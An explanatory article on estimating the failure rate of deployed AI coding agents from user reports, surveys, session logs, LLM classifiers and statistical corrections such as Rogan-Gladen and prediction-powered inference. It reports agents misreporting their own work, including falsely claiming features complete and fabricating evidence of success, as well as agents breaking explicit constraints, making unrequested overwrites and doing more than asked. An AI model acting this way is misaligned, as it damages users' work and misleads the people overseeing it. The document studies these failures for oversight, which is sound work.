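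A change in the reporting fraction is much harder to rule out. An easier feedback form might raise the last step of the chain from 8% to 16%, which would double the reports. An agent that announced every unrequested overwrite, as Claude Code did to the developer on Reddit, would have an even larger effect. All the affected users would know what had happened, and if 8% of them reported it, there would be 400 reports instead of 80, even though the agent had become more honest. If an update instead makes the agent's summaries more reassuring, fewer users will check its work, and reports may fall while the failures continue.

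Duplicates are a smaller problem, at least for reports sent through the operator's own channels. One user may report the same failure to support, in a public issue and on a forum. The operator can merge reports from the same account, but it often can't tell who wrote an anonymous post.

Publicity can affect several steps at once. After a story about deleted files, some users will look through their own folders for the first time in weeks, and others will decide to report a loss they had already noticed. Many of these reports will be true but may concern failures from earlier months, so the operator should date each failure by the session in which it happened, not by the day the report arrived. Some users will also blame the agent for files that another program deleted. With a full log of the session, the operator can check whether the agent touched the file.

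Moderate changes in these factors can together double the number of reports while the failure rate stays the same. This happens, for example, if sessions rise by 25%, the fraction of failures reported by 28%, and the number of reports per reported failure by 25%.

If crash reports stay at 180 while overwrite reports double, heavier use or a better feedback form is an unlikely explanation, since either should have raised both. Publicity about deleted files or a real fault in the latest version could still explain the increase. The operator would have good reason to search the logs at once. A later section describes complaints that proved right when the company's own tests had shown nothing wrong.

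### What developers believe about their own speed

Surveys also collect users' opinions, but they often ask about something much harder to judge than whether a file is missing, such as how much time AI saves. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

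The developers also reported the measured times themselves, but they did so task by task. Because each task was randomly assigned to a condition, nobody had to imagine how long it would have taken under the other one, which is the comparison the developers got wrong.

The slowdown has probably ended. METR started a second trial in August 2025, with later tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. In February, METR (2026) estimated that AI had cut the time tasks took by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges included no effect, and METR considers the results unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the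 estimates, and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year before.

The first trial still shows a gap of about 40 percentage points between what developers believed and what the researchers measured. METR kept this gap in mind when it surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR (2026) reports that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. On questions about the value of the work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap, gave the lowest estimates of added value. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

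None of this is a good reason to doubt a user who reports a missing file, because she can check the folder, whereas she can't observe how her afternoon would have gone without the agent. The trial is a better reason to distrust questions such as "How often does the agent make mistakes?" or "Has it got worse since last month?", which ask users to estimate a rate from memory. An operator will learn more by asking about one kind of event in one recent session.

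### Asking a random sample of users

The operator can choose sessions at random and ask the users what happened, instead of waiting for complaints. Suppose it picks 20,000 of the million sessions and asks each user the next day whether the agent deleted or overwrote a file they had not asked it to touch. About 100 of those sessions will contain the failure.

Even if everyone answers truthfully, only about 20 will say yes, because users notice the damage in 40% of cases and correctly blame the agent in half of those. The survey's estimate would be 0.1%, which is a fifth of the true rate but much closer to it than the 0.008% from unprompted reports. Asking everyone saves users the effort of filing a report, but they still can't report damage they haven't noticed. It would help to show each user a list of the files the agent changed or deleted in the session and ask whether any of the changes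 were unwelcome.

Mistaken answers, by contrast, raise the count. If 0.5% of the users whose sessions went well say yes, because they misread the question or are thinking of another day, they add about 100 false cases to the 20 true ones. The operator would need to check every yes against the log.

And most people won't answer. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, though the rate was much higher among its staff and their contacts. METR's survey was long, and a single question inside a coding tool should get a higher response rate. But at 2%, the operator would get 400 answers, and the agent would have destroyed a file only about twice in those sessions. The operator could fix that part of the problem by asking more people.

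Asking more people does not help if those who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose that 10% of users respond overall, but 30% of those who know they lost a file do, because they are angry. The operator would get six true reports among 2,004 answers, a rate of 0.3%, which is three times what it would have found if everyone had replied. If those users had instead given up on the product and only 5% of them answered, the operator would get one report among 1,999 answers, or 0.05%. The overall response rate would be 10% in both cases, so the operator could not use it to tell which had happened. METR's second trial had a similar problem when the developers who expected most from AI stayed away.

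Unlike most people who run surveys, the operator has logs for the users who didn't reply. It can check whether their sessions were longer, contained more pushback or involved more deleted files, and give more weight to answers from people whose sessions resemble theirs. This corrects only for differences that the logs record, and they may not show whether a developer has opened the damaged file.

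The operator can also pick some of the silent users at random and try much harder to reach them, by phoning them or offering them money. METR paid about 70% of its participants an average of $200 each. At that price, answers from 1,000 silent users would cost $200,000 and cover about five sessions with an overwritten file, if those users were affected as often as everyone else. A single question should cost far less than METR's long survey. But some people will refuse any offer, and the operator will still have to guess whether they lost more files than the people who answered.

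## What logs record and what they miss

Logs record a session even if the user notices nothing wrong and never answers a survey. The imaginary agent's 5,000 overwrites are therefore easier to find in logs than in the support inbox, which received 80 reports. But logs list events, and someone has to work out which ones were failures. An error code needs little interpretation, but it is weak evidence of whether the user got what they wanted. A language model that reads the whole session can judge that better, but its judgments are harder to check.

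### Error codes and interruptions

When a tool call fails, the software that ran it usually returns an error. These errors show crashes, lost connections, badly formed commands and attempts to read files that don't exist. Cursor, a code editor with its own agent, sorts them by cause, as Heule and Katz describe in *Continually improving our agent harness*. The categories include mistakes by the model, outages at outside services, timeouts and calls that the user cancelled. Cursor treats any error of unknown cause as a bug in the harness, the software around the model, and an alert goes off when such errors pass a fixed rate for any tool. Errors of known cause trigger an alert only when they rise well above the usual level for that tool and model, because some are normal.

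A search that finds nothing is a typical false positive. The standard search program, grep, returns an error code when it finds no match, so a log may show a failed command even though the agent learned what it needed to know.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the log showed no error when the agent first went wrong. The paper analyses 1,794 runs by 2025 models on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. In this run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a project's Git repository. At step 2, it ran a command that should have moved it into the repository, but the command had no effect and returned no error. The agent then built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error came at step 23, when Git reported that the folder was not a repository.

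In that study, errors appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones, but the agent responded to them differently. In 92% of the successful runs, it reacted to at least one error while it could still recover, compared with 37% of the failed runs. A deployed agent's error rate can therefore be accurate and still reveal little about how well it works. Zed's *Agent Metrics*, a public page run by the maker of another code editor, defines the error rate as the percentage of turns that end in a failure status. A turn in which the agent overwrites the wrong file and finishes normally does not count as an error. Zed warns that its figures describe behaviour and response time, and can't show whether an agent helped.

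Interruptions reflect the user's judgement. Counting them captures failures that a user can see as they happen, such as an agent editing the wrong file or repeatedly trying the same thing. The count misses failures that nobody is there to stop, such as an agent overwriting a file while the developer is at lunch. It can also include cases where the agent was working well, since a developer may interrupt it after remembering that a colleague already fixed the bug.

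How often users interrupt an agent also depends on their experience. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reproduced in The Greek Courier, found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5% of turns and more experienced users in around 9%. The experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step, so they may have been replacing step-by-step approval with interruptions. At these rates, if experienced users went from taking none of an agent's turns to taking half, interruptions would rise from 5% to about 7% of turns even if the agent had not changed.

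Claude Code records the source of each decision to allow or reject a tool call, and that source can be either the user or a company's settings. An analyst who counted every rejection as a sign of user dissatisfaction would include rejections that came from the company's settings.

### Discarded code and pushback

Cursor also measures a "Keep Rate", the fraction of an agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed periods. A low rate can mean that users rewrote the code by hand or asked the agent to redo it. The Keep Rate is one of the few signals that can detect when users discard the agent's work without commenting.

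But code can disappear for reasons unrelated to its quality. If the invoice developer's shop changes its payment company a month later, she will delete good code that handled the old one. Cursor could avoid most such false positives by checking after a day, but it would then miss bugs that take weeks to appear. Keep Rate also misses damage that adds no code, so an agent that deletes a folder of product photos and writes ten useful lines has a Keep Rate of 100%.

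To detect pushback, Cursor has a language model read the user's reply to the agent's first output. Heule and Katz regard a user moving on to the next feature as a strong sign that the agent succeeded, and a pasted error message as a reliable sign that it failed. Both signs will sometimes be wrong. The invoice developer might well have moved on to the next feature if she had not opened her sample file that day. A developer may also paste an error from a program the agent has never touched, because she wants help with it next.

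These mistakes do limited harm when Cursor compares two versions of its harness on live users, which is its main use of the signal. If the mistakes are about equally common in both groups, the better version will usually still score better. They matter far more to an operator that wants to know the failure rate itself.

### Reading the whole session

A language model that reads a whole session can detect failures that produce no error or user complaint, such as when the agent ignores an instruction from six turns earlier or claims to have run tests that it never ran.

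A review of the logs can wrongly report a failure, for example if the agent ran the tests but the log didn't keep that step. It will also miss a failure if the log doesn't contain what the user needed. Suppose the agent puts the wrong tax rate on a shop's invoices, and the correct rate is in an email from the developer's accountant. The review would miss the error because the log contains only a plausible rate, working code and no objection.

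Zhao and colleagues tested how much knowing a task's requirements helps a model detect failing runs. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the first part of a run and asked whether the run was already beyond recovery. When it answered yes, it was right 82% of the time. But it caught only 18% of these runs when given just the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. For failures in which the agent had neglected a stated requirement, the share it caught rose from 3% to 22%.

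A detector run on finished sessions should do better because its input includes how each session ended. It will still need the requirements, and users of deployed agents don't write many of them down.

### Meta's classifiers

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reports on Meta's use of language-model detectors on its own developers' sessions. These developers use an agent inside a code editor, which has "Like" and "Dislike" buttons. The team read hundreds of disliked sessions and grouped the problems into four types: the agent did not follow instructions, made unrequested changes, got stuck in a loop, or kept making failed tool calls without correcting itself.

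The team built a yes-or-no classifier for each type and included examples from real complaints in its instructions. Of the several models they tried, Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall. They required a precision of at least 80% because they planned to base fixes on the results.

The classifiers then ran on 10% of Meta's daily traffic, or about 8,000 sessions. The team also ran them on a random sample from five consecutive weeks. (The paper gives the size of this sample as 42,920 sessions in one place and 42,807 in another, and its percentages fit the smaller number.) The classifiers marked 12,499 of the sampled sessions, or 29.2%. Nanda and colleagues also compared two newer models that the agent could run on:

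| Type of failure | Sessions marked | Share of sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 6,827 | 15.95% | 18.69% | 13.19% |
| Repeated tool call failures | 6,001 | 14.02% | 10.99% | 11.08% |
| Unrequested changes | 2,833 | 6.62% | 6.55% | 5.2% |
| Infinite loops | 2,232 | 5.21% | 2.18% | 3.59% |
| Any of the four | 12,499 | 29.2% | | |

The four types add up to more than 12,499 because some sessions contained more than one type. Opus followed instructions better than Sonnet and made fewer unrequested changes, but it got stuck in loops about 65% more often. The difference in tool call failures could easily be due to chance. The paper doesn't describe assigning the models to developers at random, so part of the contrast may come from the tasks, since developers may have given Opus the harder ones.

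Nanda and colleagues give no recall for these classifiers, so nobody can tell from the paper whether 29.2% is too high or too low. If precision was exactly 80%, about 10,000 of the marked sessions really contained a failure. If those were nine-tenths of all the affected sessions, the true share was about 26%. If they were only half, it was about 47%. A strict precision requirement tends to lower recall, because a classifier that must rarely be wrong has to let doubtful cases go. (The next section explains how to correct for both kinds of error.)

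The list of four failure types depends on who pressed "Dislike", but the counts don't, because the classifiers can find a loop even in a session that nobody rated. A failure that users seldom notice would rarely have led to a dislike, so the team was unlikely to include it in the list. Invisible damage to a data file might count as an unrequested change, but no classifier checks for code that works at first and breaks a month later. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their types leave out some misbehaviour.

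Wink is mainly meant to correct the agent while it works. A second model checks the session every few steps and, if it detects a failure, sends the agent advice that the user doesn't see. How well this appears to work depends greatly on the signal. A language model judged that the agent had recovered in 91% of 5,194 sessions with a single piece of advice. On a separate part of live traffic, the checks found misbehaviour 15.1% of the time with advice and 18.6% without it, a reduction of about a fifth. When Meta split its traffic in half for 15 days, the advice reduced failed tool calls from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls and interventions by engineers by 4.2%.

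The 91% is the least useful of these figures for measuring Wink's effect because it has no comparison group, and the team noticed that some agents had recovered before the advice arrived. The smaller effects come from comparing sessions with and without advice. They are smaller partly because they cover all sessions, including the majority in which nothing had gone wrong.

### Failures that developers objected to

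Tang and colleagues searched 20,574 sessions for developers' objections. SpecStory, a tool that saves chat histories as files, recorded 14,789 of them, which developers had placed in public repositories between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from the SWE-chat collection.

GPT-5.4 identified possible episodes and then checked them in a second pass. It processed each session as a whole because a complaint in the eighth turn may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third.

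The second pass rejected 13,778 claims from the first pass, and 58% of these relied on something the session log didn't show. The most common mistake, in about 4,900 claims, was saying that the agent had left a task undone when it might have done it outside the recorded chat. In about 1,800 others, the session ended before the agent had a chance to finish.

Most of the remaining rejected claims described behaviour that the first pass flagged but the developer had not complained about. About 2,060 of these claims concerned actions that nobody had requested. Rejecting them was right for a study of developers' objections, but would be a mistake for the imaginary operator, which counts every unrequested overwrite whether or not the user complains. A few of those claims may describe such overwrites.

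The wording of the second pass's instructions also matters a great deal. When the team removed the detailed descriptions of invalid claims, the share of claims that survived on a test set rose from 56% to 74%. The team read 30 of the additional surviving claims and found that 27 were wrong. Changing the model mattered less. On 500 sessions, Claude Opus 4.8 found 362 episodes and GPT-5.4 found 340. These similar totals give some reassurance about the overall rate, though the two models may not have found the same episodes.

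The human checks of precision and coverage measured only how well the method finds objections, not how many failures passed without one.

For the imaginary agent, that gap would be large. Users know that the agent damaged a file in only 1,000 of the 5,000 sessions where it did, so a perfect detector of objections would find at most 1,000, giving a failure rate of 0.1% instead of 0.5%. The measured rate would be even lower, because some users discover the damage after the session ends and others restore the file without comment. It would still be much better than the 0.008% from user reports. But users have to notice the damage and blame the agent before they complain in the session, just as they do before they report it, so the log-based count has some of the same bias.

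Tang and colleagues' full list has seven main forms, which can overlap:

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editors | Terminals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
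| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Issued a malformed command | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In one case of misreporting, a developer asked the agent to confirm that a feature was complete. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, and the developer next sent an error message about a missing database column.

This ranking partly reflects what developers bother to mention. A developer will probably protest if an agent touches a database she told it to leave alone, but she may fix a small bug in a code editor herself because that is faster than describing it. Tang and colleagues therefore think their data captures broken constraints more completely than minor coding errors. Developers may also undo unrequested work without comment. Among problems whose ending was logged, developers had taken over more often for unrequested work than for any other form (13%), and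 the researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining what to reverse.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the rate of episodes fell by about eight per 1,000 turns each month. Broken constraints and misreporting made up a growing share of episodes, while the shares of misdiagnoses, unrequested work and faulty code fell. The increase in broken constraints also appeared when code editors and terminals were analysed separately. The increase in misreporting is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant in either one alone.

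The rate may well have fallen because agents improved, but other changes could also explain it. Terminal sessions, which have fewer episodes per turn, became more common over the period. Developers may also have watched their agents less closely as they came to trust them, and so objected to fewer failures even if the agents failed just as often.

### What never reaches the log

Software writes logs automatically, and each entry is usually accurate. But only some events produce an entry, and only some people can read the logs.

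Agents take some actions through programs that keep no detailed record. If the agent runs a script that deletes 50,000 files, the log may contain only one successful command. Anthropic notes that Claude Code doesn't pass its logging settings to the programs it starts, so a script won't automatically send its records to the place where Claude Code's logs go.

Two logs of the same work can also disagree. In *Tracing the Messy Middle*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 51 sessions with four agents over 93 days. They compared the transcripts that the agents saved with the records of a gateway, a program that passes an agent's requests on to a language model. The transcripts contained 6,775 requests, but the gateway had recorded only 91 of them. A company that relied on the gateway would have missed the other 98.7%, which came from agents that developers used through a subscription and did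 not go through the gateway. This was one small deployment, and the gap may be much smaller elsewhere.

In a separate test of 60 requests, the transcript listed Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, but the gateway record showed that every request had gone to MiniMax-M2.7. Anyone who calculated failure rates by model from the transcript alone would have attributed MiniMax's failures to Claude. Neither record showed whether the developer accepted the result. Hou and colleagues point out that an abandoned session looks the same as one whose result hasn't appeared yet, so an analyst has to choose a waiting period and count any session without a result by then as a failure.

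Logs and detectors also often leave out parts of long sessions. Claude Code shortens any piece of recorded content over 60 KB by default. Tang and colleagues kept every user message in full but trimmed the middle of long agent turns, leaving 5,000 characters per turn in short sessions and as few as 500 in very long ones. Long sessions therefore lose the most text, even though they offer the most opportunities for failure. To check whether trimming affected their results, Tang and colleagues analysed 30 sessions again without it. Of all the episodes found in either version, 82% appeared in both. They took this as a sign that trimming rarely changes the result, but nearly one episode in five appeared in only one version.

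Some sessions leave no log. When an organisation exports its Claude Code records, developers or a project's settings can switch off parts of the export unless an administrator has locked them. If the program that supplies the export's login details breaks, the organisation receives nothing until someone fixes it. Missing sessions distort the measured failure rate when failures are more or less common in them than in the rest. Suppose one in ten of the imaginary agent's sessions left no log, and those 100,000 sessions contained 1,000 of the 5,000 overwrites. A perfect search of the remaining logs would find 4,000 failures in 900,000 sessions, a rate of 0.44% instead of the true 0.5%.

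Privacy rules can remove the details that show whether a logged action did harm. By default, Claude Code's detailed traces omit users' messages, the details of each tool call and the content of files. An organisation must turn on two settings before the traces include what the agent wrote to a file. Without this information, the harmless edit to the invoice developer's date code and the overwrite of her sample orders would both appear as successful file changes. Zed doesn't collect prompts or code for its public figures, which helps explain why it measures failure by status alone.

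An operator can let a language model read the sessions and show its staff only the totals. In a report on how people use Claude Code, Anthropic used what it calls a privacy-preserving analysis to study about 400,000 sessions from around 235,000 people. Such methods protect users and can cover a huge number of sessions. But if nobody may open the transcripts, the operator can't check whether the model labelled them correctly. It then needs a smaller set of sessions that users have agreed to share, and those users may not be typical.

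Changes to the logging software can also look like changes in the agent. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code can record the output of web searches and of tools that connect it to outside services, which earlier versions did not. A detector that searches tool output for signs of trouble would find more of them after the update, even if the agent's behavior hadn't changed. Old records can also have gaps. In Tang and colleagues' data, 44% of sessions don't identify the agent used, mostly because early SpecStory files left it out.

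### Failures that raise no error

Christopher Meiklejohn has been building a social app for live music, mostly by directing AI agents. One feature was supposed to mark each concert as live when it started, so that the app could notify fans and open a chat. It launched on 21 March and did nothing, Meiklejohn (2026) recounts in *The Feature That Has Never Worked*. The program checked every scheduled concert once a minute, but the server had no time zone data, so it couldn't work out the local time and skipped them all, logging no errors or warnings. Five days later, a different fault stopped the feature again, and two days of concerts passed before anyone noticed.

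The clean logs in this story came from the app. The log of the coding session probably wouldn't have helped either, because the fault appeared only when the code ran on the real server. The session would have looked to a detector like an agent building a feature and finishing its work.

Another failure happened within a session. Meiklejohn asked Claude to find the coordinates of every concert venue, and the job appeared complete. While investigating a later fault, he discovered that 204 of the 684 scheduled concerts had no coordinates.

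He also requires the agent to record its own mistakes in a database, which had 64 incidents by early April. Thirteen of them, about a fifth, involved a hidden failure. That count includes only hidden failures that eventually came to light, so we can't use it to estimate how common they are. The records also come from one person's experiment.

Broader evidence suggests that agents overlook their own failures. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark where agents extend the same program in stages, the agents failed to notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. Their behaviour also barely changed. For nine agents running in Claude Code, the median number of tool calls was 4% to 18% higher after a failed stage than after a successful one, and Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its calls on testing in both cases. A detector that looks for signs of struggle would therefore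 find very little in such a log.

An operator also can't rely on the agent's tests or on its closing message, which is just text that the agent wrote. In *FeatureArc*, even when the agents' tests targeted every requirement, 45% of stages failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, though those were older models.

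Meiklejohn could have caught his first fault by counting the concerts that had started but the app still listed as scheduled. The imaginary operator could similarly compare the user's files before and after each session. That would reveal every deletion and overwrite, including those a script made, even if there was no error or complaint. It would also reveal the millions of changes that users wanted, and a detector would still have to distinguish those from the unwanted ones.

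## Correcting a log-based rate for detection errors

The imaginary operator's detector marked 13,950 of the month's million sessions, or 1.4%, although the agent damaged a file in only 0.5%. An operator that knows how often its detector errs can calculate the true rate of 0.5% from the 1.4%. But it has to estimate those error rates by having people read sessions, and for a rare failure the estimates must be extremely accurate.

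### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Suppose the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It marks 4,000 of the 5,000 sessions with an unrequested overwrite, and 9,950 of the 995,000 without one:

| | Failure present | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | 4,000 | 9,950 | 13,950 |
| Not marked | 1,000 | 985,050 | 986,050 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Its precision is 4,000 out of 13,950, or 28.7%. Every marked session is either a real failure or a false alarm, so

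marked rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives

true rate = (marked rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the imaginary agent, that is (1.395% − 1%) / (80% − 1%), or 0.5%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers, and shows that an imperfect judge's raw figure is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. The imaginary detector would overstate any failure rate below about 4.8% and understate any rate above it.

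The correction matters most for rare events. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The model had a recall of 87.1% and a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. With those error rates, the correction cuts a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves a raw rate of 20% almost unchanged.

The formula can't help if the detector never marks anything, because it then returns only zero or a negative number. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one test batch, but human review of the same batch found 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the language model behind the check wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, but the check didn't use these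 notes. It failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a fixed rule.

### How accurate the false-alarm rate must be

The imaginary operator doesn't know that its false-alarm rate is 1%. If it has the right recall but a slightly wrong false-alarm rate, its estimate changes a lot:

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.13% |
| 0.9% | 0.63% |
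| 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 1.1% | 0.37% |
| 1.4% | 0% |
| 1.8% | below zero |

If an operator assumes a false-positive rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, it subtracts about 1,000 sessions too many from a million. That is a quarter of the 4,000 real failures that the detector marked, so the estimate falls by a quarter. Errors in recall affect the estimate less. Assuming a recall of 70% or 90% instead of 80% would give an estimate of 0.57% or 0.44%.

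Suppose people read 1,000 sessions, confirm that none contains the failure, and find that the detector marked 10 of them. The best estimate of the false-alarm rate is 1%, but its 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the result) runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Even if the true rate were 1.4%, a test of this size would produce 10 or fewer false alarms about one time in six. So the operator can't tell whether its agent damages files in one session in 90 or never does.

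Estimating the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would require reading about 38,000 clean sessions. At ten minutes each, that is more than 6,000 hours. Even then, the estimated failure rate could be anywhere from 0.37% to 0.63%.

Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend titles that aren't in a catalogue, and used another model to check the titles. For a film dataset, one of the checker's two error rates was estimated from only three labelled titles. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, so the paper kept the uncorrected rates as its main results.

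### Using old error rates on a new agent

As Lee and colleagues point out, the Rogan-Gladen formula works even if the validation sessions contain a different share of failures from the real logs, as long as the detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in both. An operator can therefore collect extra examples of a rare failure for validation. Precision, by contrast, depends on how common the failure is. The imaginary detector has a precision of 28.7% in the real logs, but in a validation set of 1,000 failing and 1,000 clean sessions, it would mark 800 of the failing sessions and 10 of the clean ones, a precision of 98.8%.

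The failing sessions still have to be typical of all failing sessions. The 80 user reports are a convenient source, but a user who reported a lost file may also have complained to the agent, which makes the failure easier to detect. A detector could find nearly all of those 80 failures and still miss most of the ones that nobody noticed.

The detector's error rates can also change when the agent changes. Suppose an update makes the agent tidy up its users' projects more often, at their request, and the detector misclassifies some of these cleanups as damage. If the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.1% and the operator keeps using the old figure, the estimated failure rate rises by about a quarter, from 0.5% to 0.63%, even though the new version damages no more files than before.

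*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found that using one set of error rates for two models could reverse their order. On biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge and the same error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen formula put Gemma behind by 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removed the confident wrong result, but made the interval too wide to be useful.

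### Reading samples of marked and unmarked sessions

The operator can avoid a separate validation set by having people read random samples of the month's sessions, some that the detector marked and some that it didn't.

If the operator's reviewers read 1,000 of the 13,950 marked sessions, they will find about 287 real failures. This implies that between 3,600 and 4,400 of the marked sessions contain a failure, so the overall failure rate is at least about 0.36%, even before anyone reads an unmarked session. Reading 1,000 marked sessions is far more informative than reading 1,000 unmarked ones, because any error in the estimate applies to 13,950 sessions instead of a million.

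The failures that the detector missed take much more work to count. About 1,000 of them are scattered among 986,050 unmarked sessions, so a sample of 2,000 will contain about two. If the readers find exactly two, the number of missed failures could plausibly be from 120 to 3,600, the detector's recall from 53% to 97%, and the total failure rate from about 0.4% to 0.8%. About one time in eight, the sample will contain no failures, and the detector will appear to have perfect recall.

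*TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that prepares AI models to run on particular hardware, checked its filtering in this way. It had found 264 relevant fault reports. Two people then read 600 of the records that the initial filter had discarded and found four more, which implied that the filter had missed about 45 in total. That gives a recall of about 85%, but with only four cases the true figure could be from 70% to 96%.

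If readers find no failures in n randomly chosen sessions, the failure rate is probably below 3/n. When the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. An operator that read 600 random sessions and found no damaged files could say only that the rate was probably below 0.5%, which is the imaginary agent's actual rate. With 100 sessions, the limit would be 3%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends reading about 100 sessions to learn what kinds of failure occur, but warns that this is too few to estimate a rare failure's rate. At a rate of 0.5%, 100 sessions would contain no failure 61% of the time.

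Reading separate samples of marked and unmarked sessions is a form of stratified sampling, in which each group is sampled at its own rate. The operator must then weight each group's result by the group's size in the full log. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) shows how much the weighting matters. A panel of language models checked 3,000 of 46,479 translations from Pali, including the 500 that seemed most likely to be wrong. It found major errors in 6.9% of the 3,000 and in 28% of those 500. Weighting by group size lowered the estimate for the whole collection to 2.9%.

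The imaginary operator could also divide its unmarked sessions. Suppose it compares users' files before and after each session and finds that the agent deleted or replaced an existing file in only 100,000 of them. All 1,000 missed failures must be in that group, so a sample of 2,000 sessions from it would contain about 20 failures instead of two. The operator could then estimate that it missed between about 600 and 1,500 failures. But it must be sure that the other 886,050 sessions contain no failures. If it only guessed this from the agent's commands, then read 500 of those sessions and found no failures, there could still be up to about 5,300 failures in the group.

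An operator with estimates of precision and recall can estimate the true rate as the marked rate × precision / recall. The precision must come from the same sessions as the marked rate. According to AEI, an American think tank, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a 2.1% rate of deceptive reasoning in one version of GPT-5 and a monitor with 81% precision and 84% recall. If 2.1% is the share of responses that the monitor marked, the corrected rate is 2.0%, because the false alarms and misses nearly cancel.

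### Prediction-powered inference

Reviewers can also read a random sample of all sessions, without regard to the detector's marks, and use the marks afterwards to improve the estimate. Suppose they read 3,000 sessions and find 18 failures, or 0.6%. The detector marked 1.7% of these sessions but only 1.395% of the full logs, so the sample probably contains more than its fair share of failures. Prediction-powered inference adjusts for this:

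estimate = failure rate in the sample + weight × (marked rate in all logs − marked rate in the sample)

The basic version uses a weight of 1, which gives an estimate of 0.3% here. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the imaginary detector, that weight is about 0.29, because an extra marked session adds only about 0.29 of a failure on average, and the estimate becomes 0.51%. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) describes how to use the same adjustment to test whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit, which may be all an operator needs to know.

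Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and choose the better one. They used 1,401 votes on Claude Opus 4 against three other models, and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the same answers. They gave each method the human votes for a random 10% of the comparisons and only the GPT models' judgments for the rest. Each method produced a 90% interval for the share of votes that Claude won, and they repeated this with 1,000 random splits.

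In some comparisons, the intervals from the uncorrected judgments never contained the true share. The Rogan-Gladen intervals always did, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide. With a width of 0.76, for example, the interval for Claude's share of the votes could run from 12% to 88%. Basic prediction-powered inference gave widths of 0.35 to 0.44, and PPI++ gave 0.27 to 0.30, while containing the true share about as often as a 90% interval should.

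PPI++ clearly did best, but the comparison leaves out using the 40 to 50 human votes alone. That would give an interval roughly 0.25 wide, so these judges seem to have added little or nothing. Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for a corrected estimate to beat one made from the same number of human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

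For the imaginary agent, the choice of method makes a large difference to what 3,000 reviews can achieve:

| How the operator uses 3,000 reviews | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random sample, Rogan-Gladen formula | 0.24 |
| Random sample, basic prediction-powered inference | 0.19 |
| Random sample, detector ignored | 0.13 |
| Random sample, PPI++ | 0.11 |
| 1,000 marked and 2,000 unmarked sessions | 0.07 |

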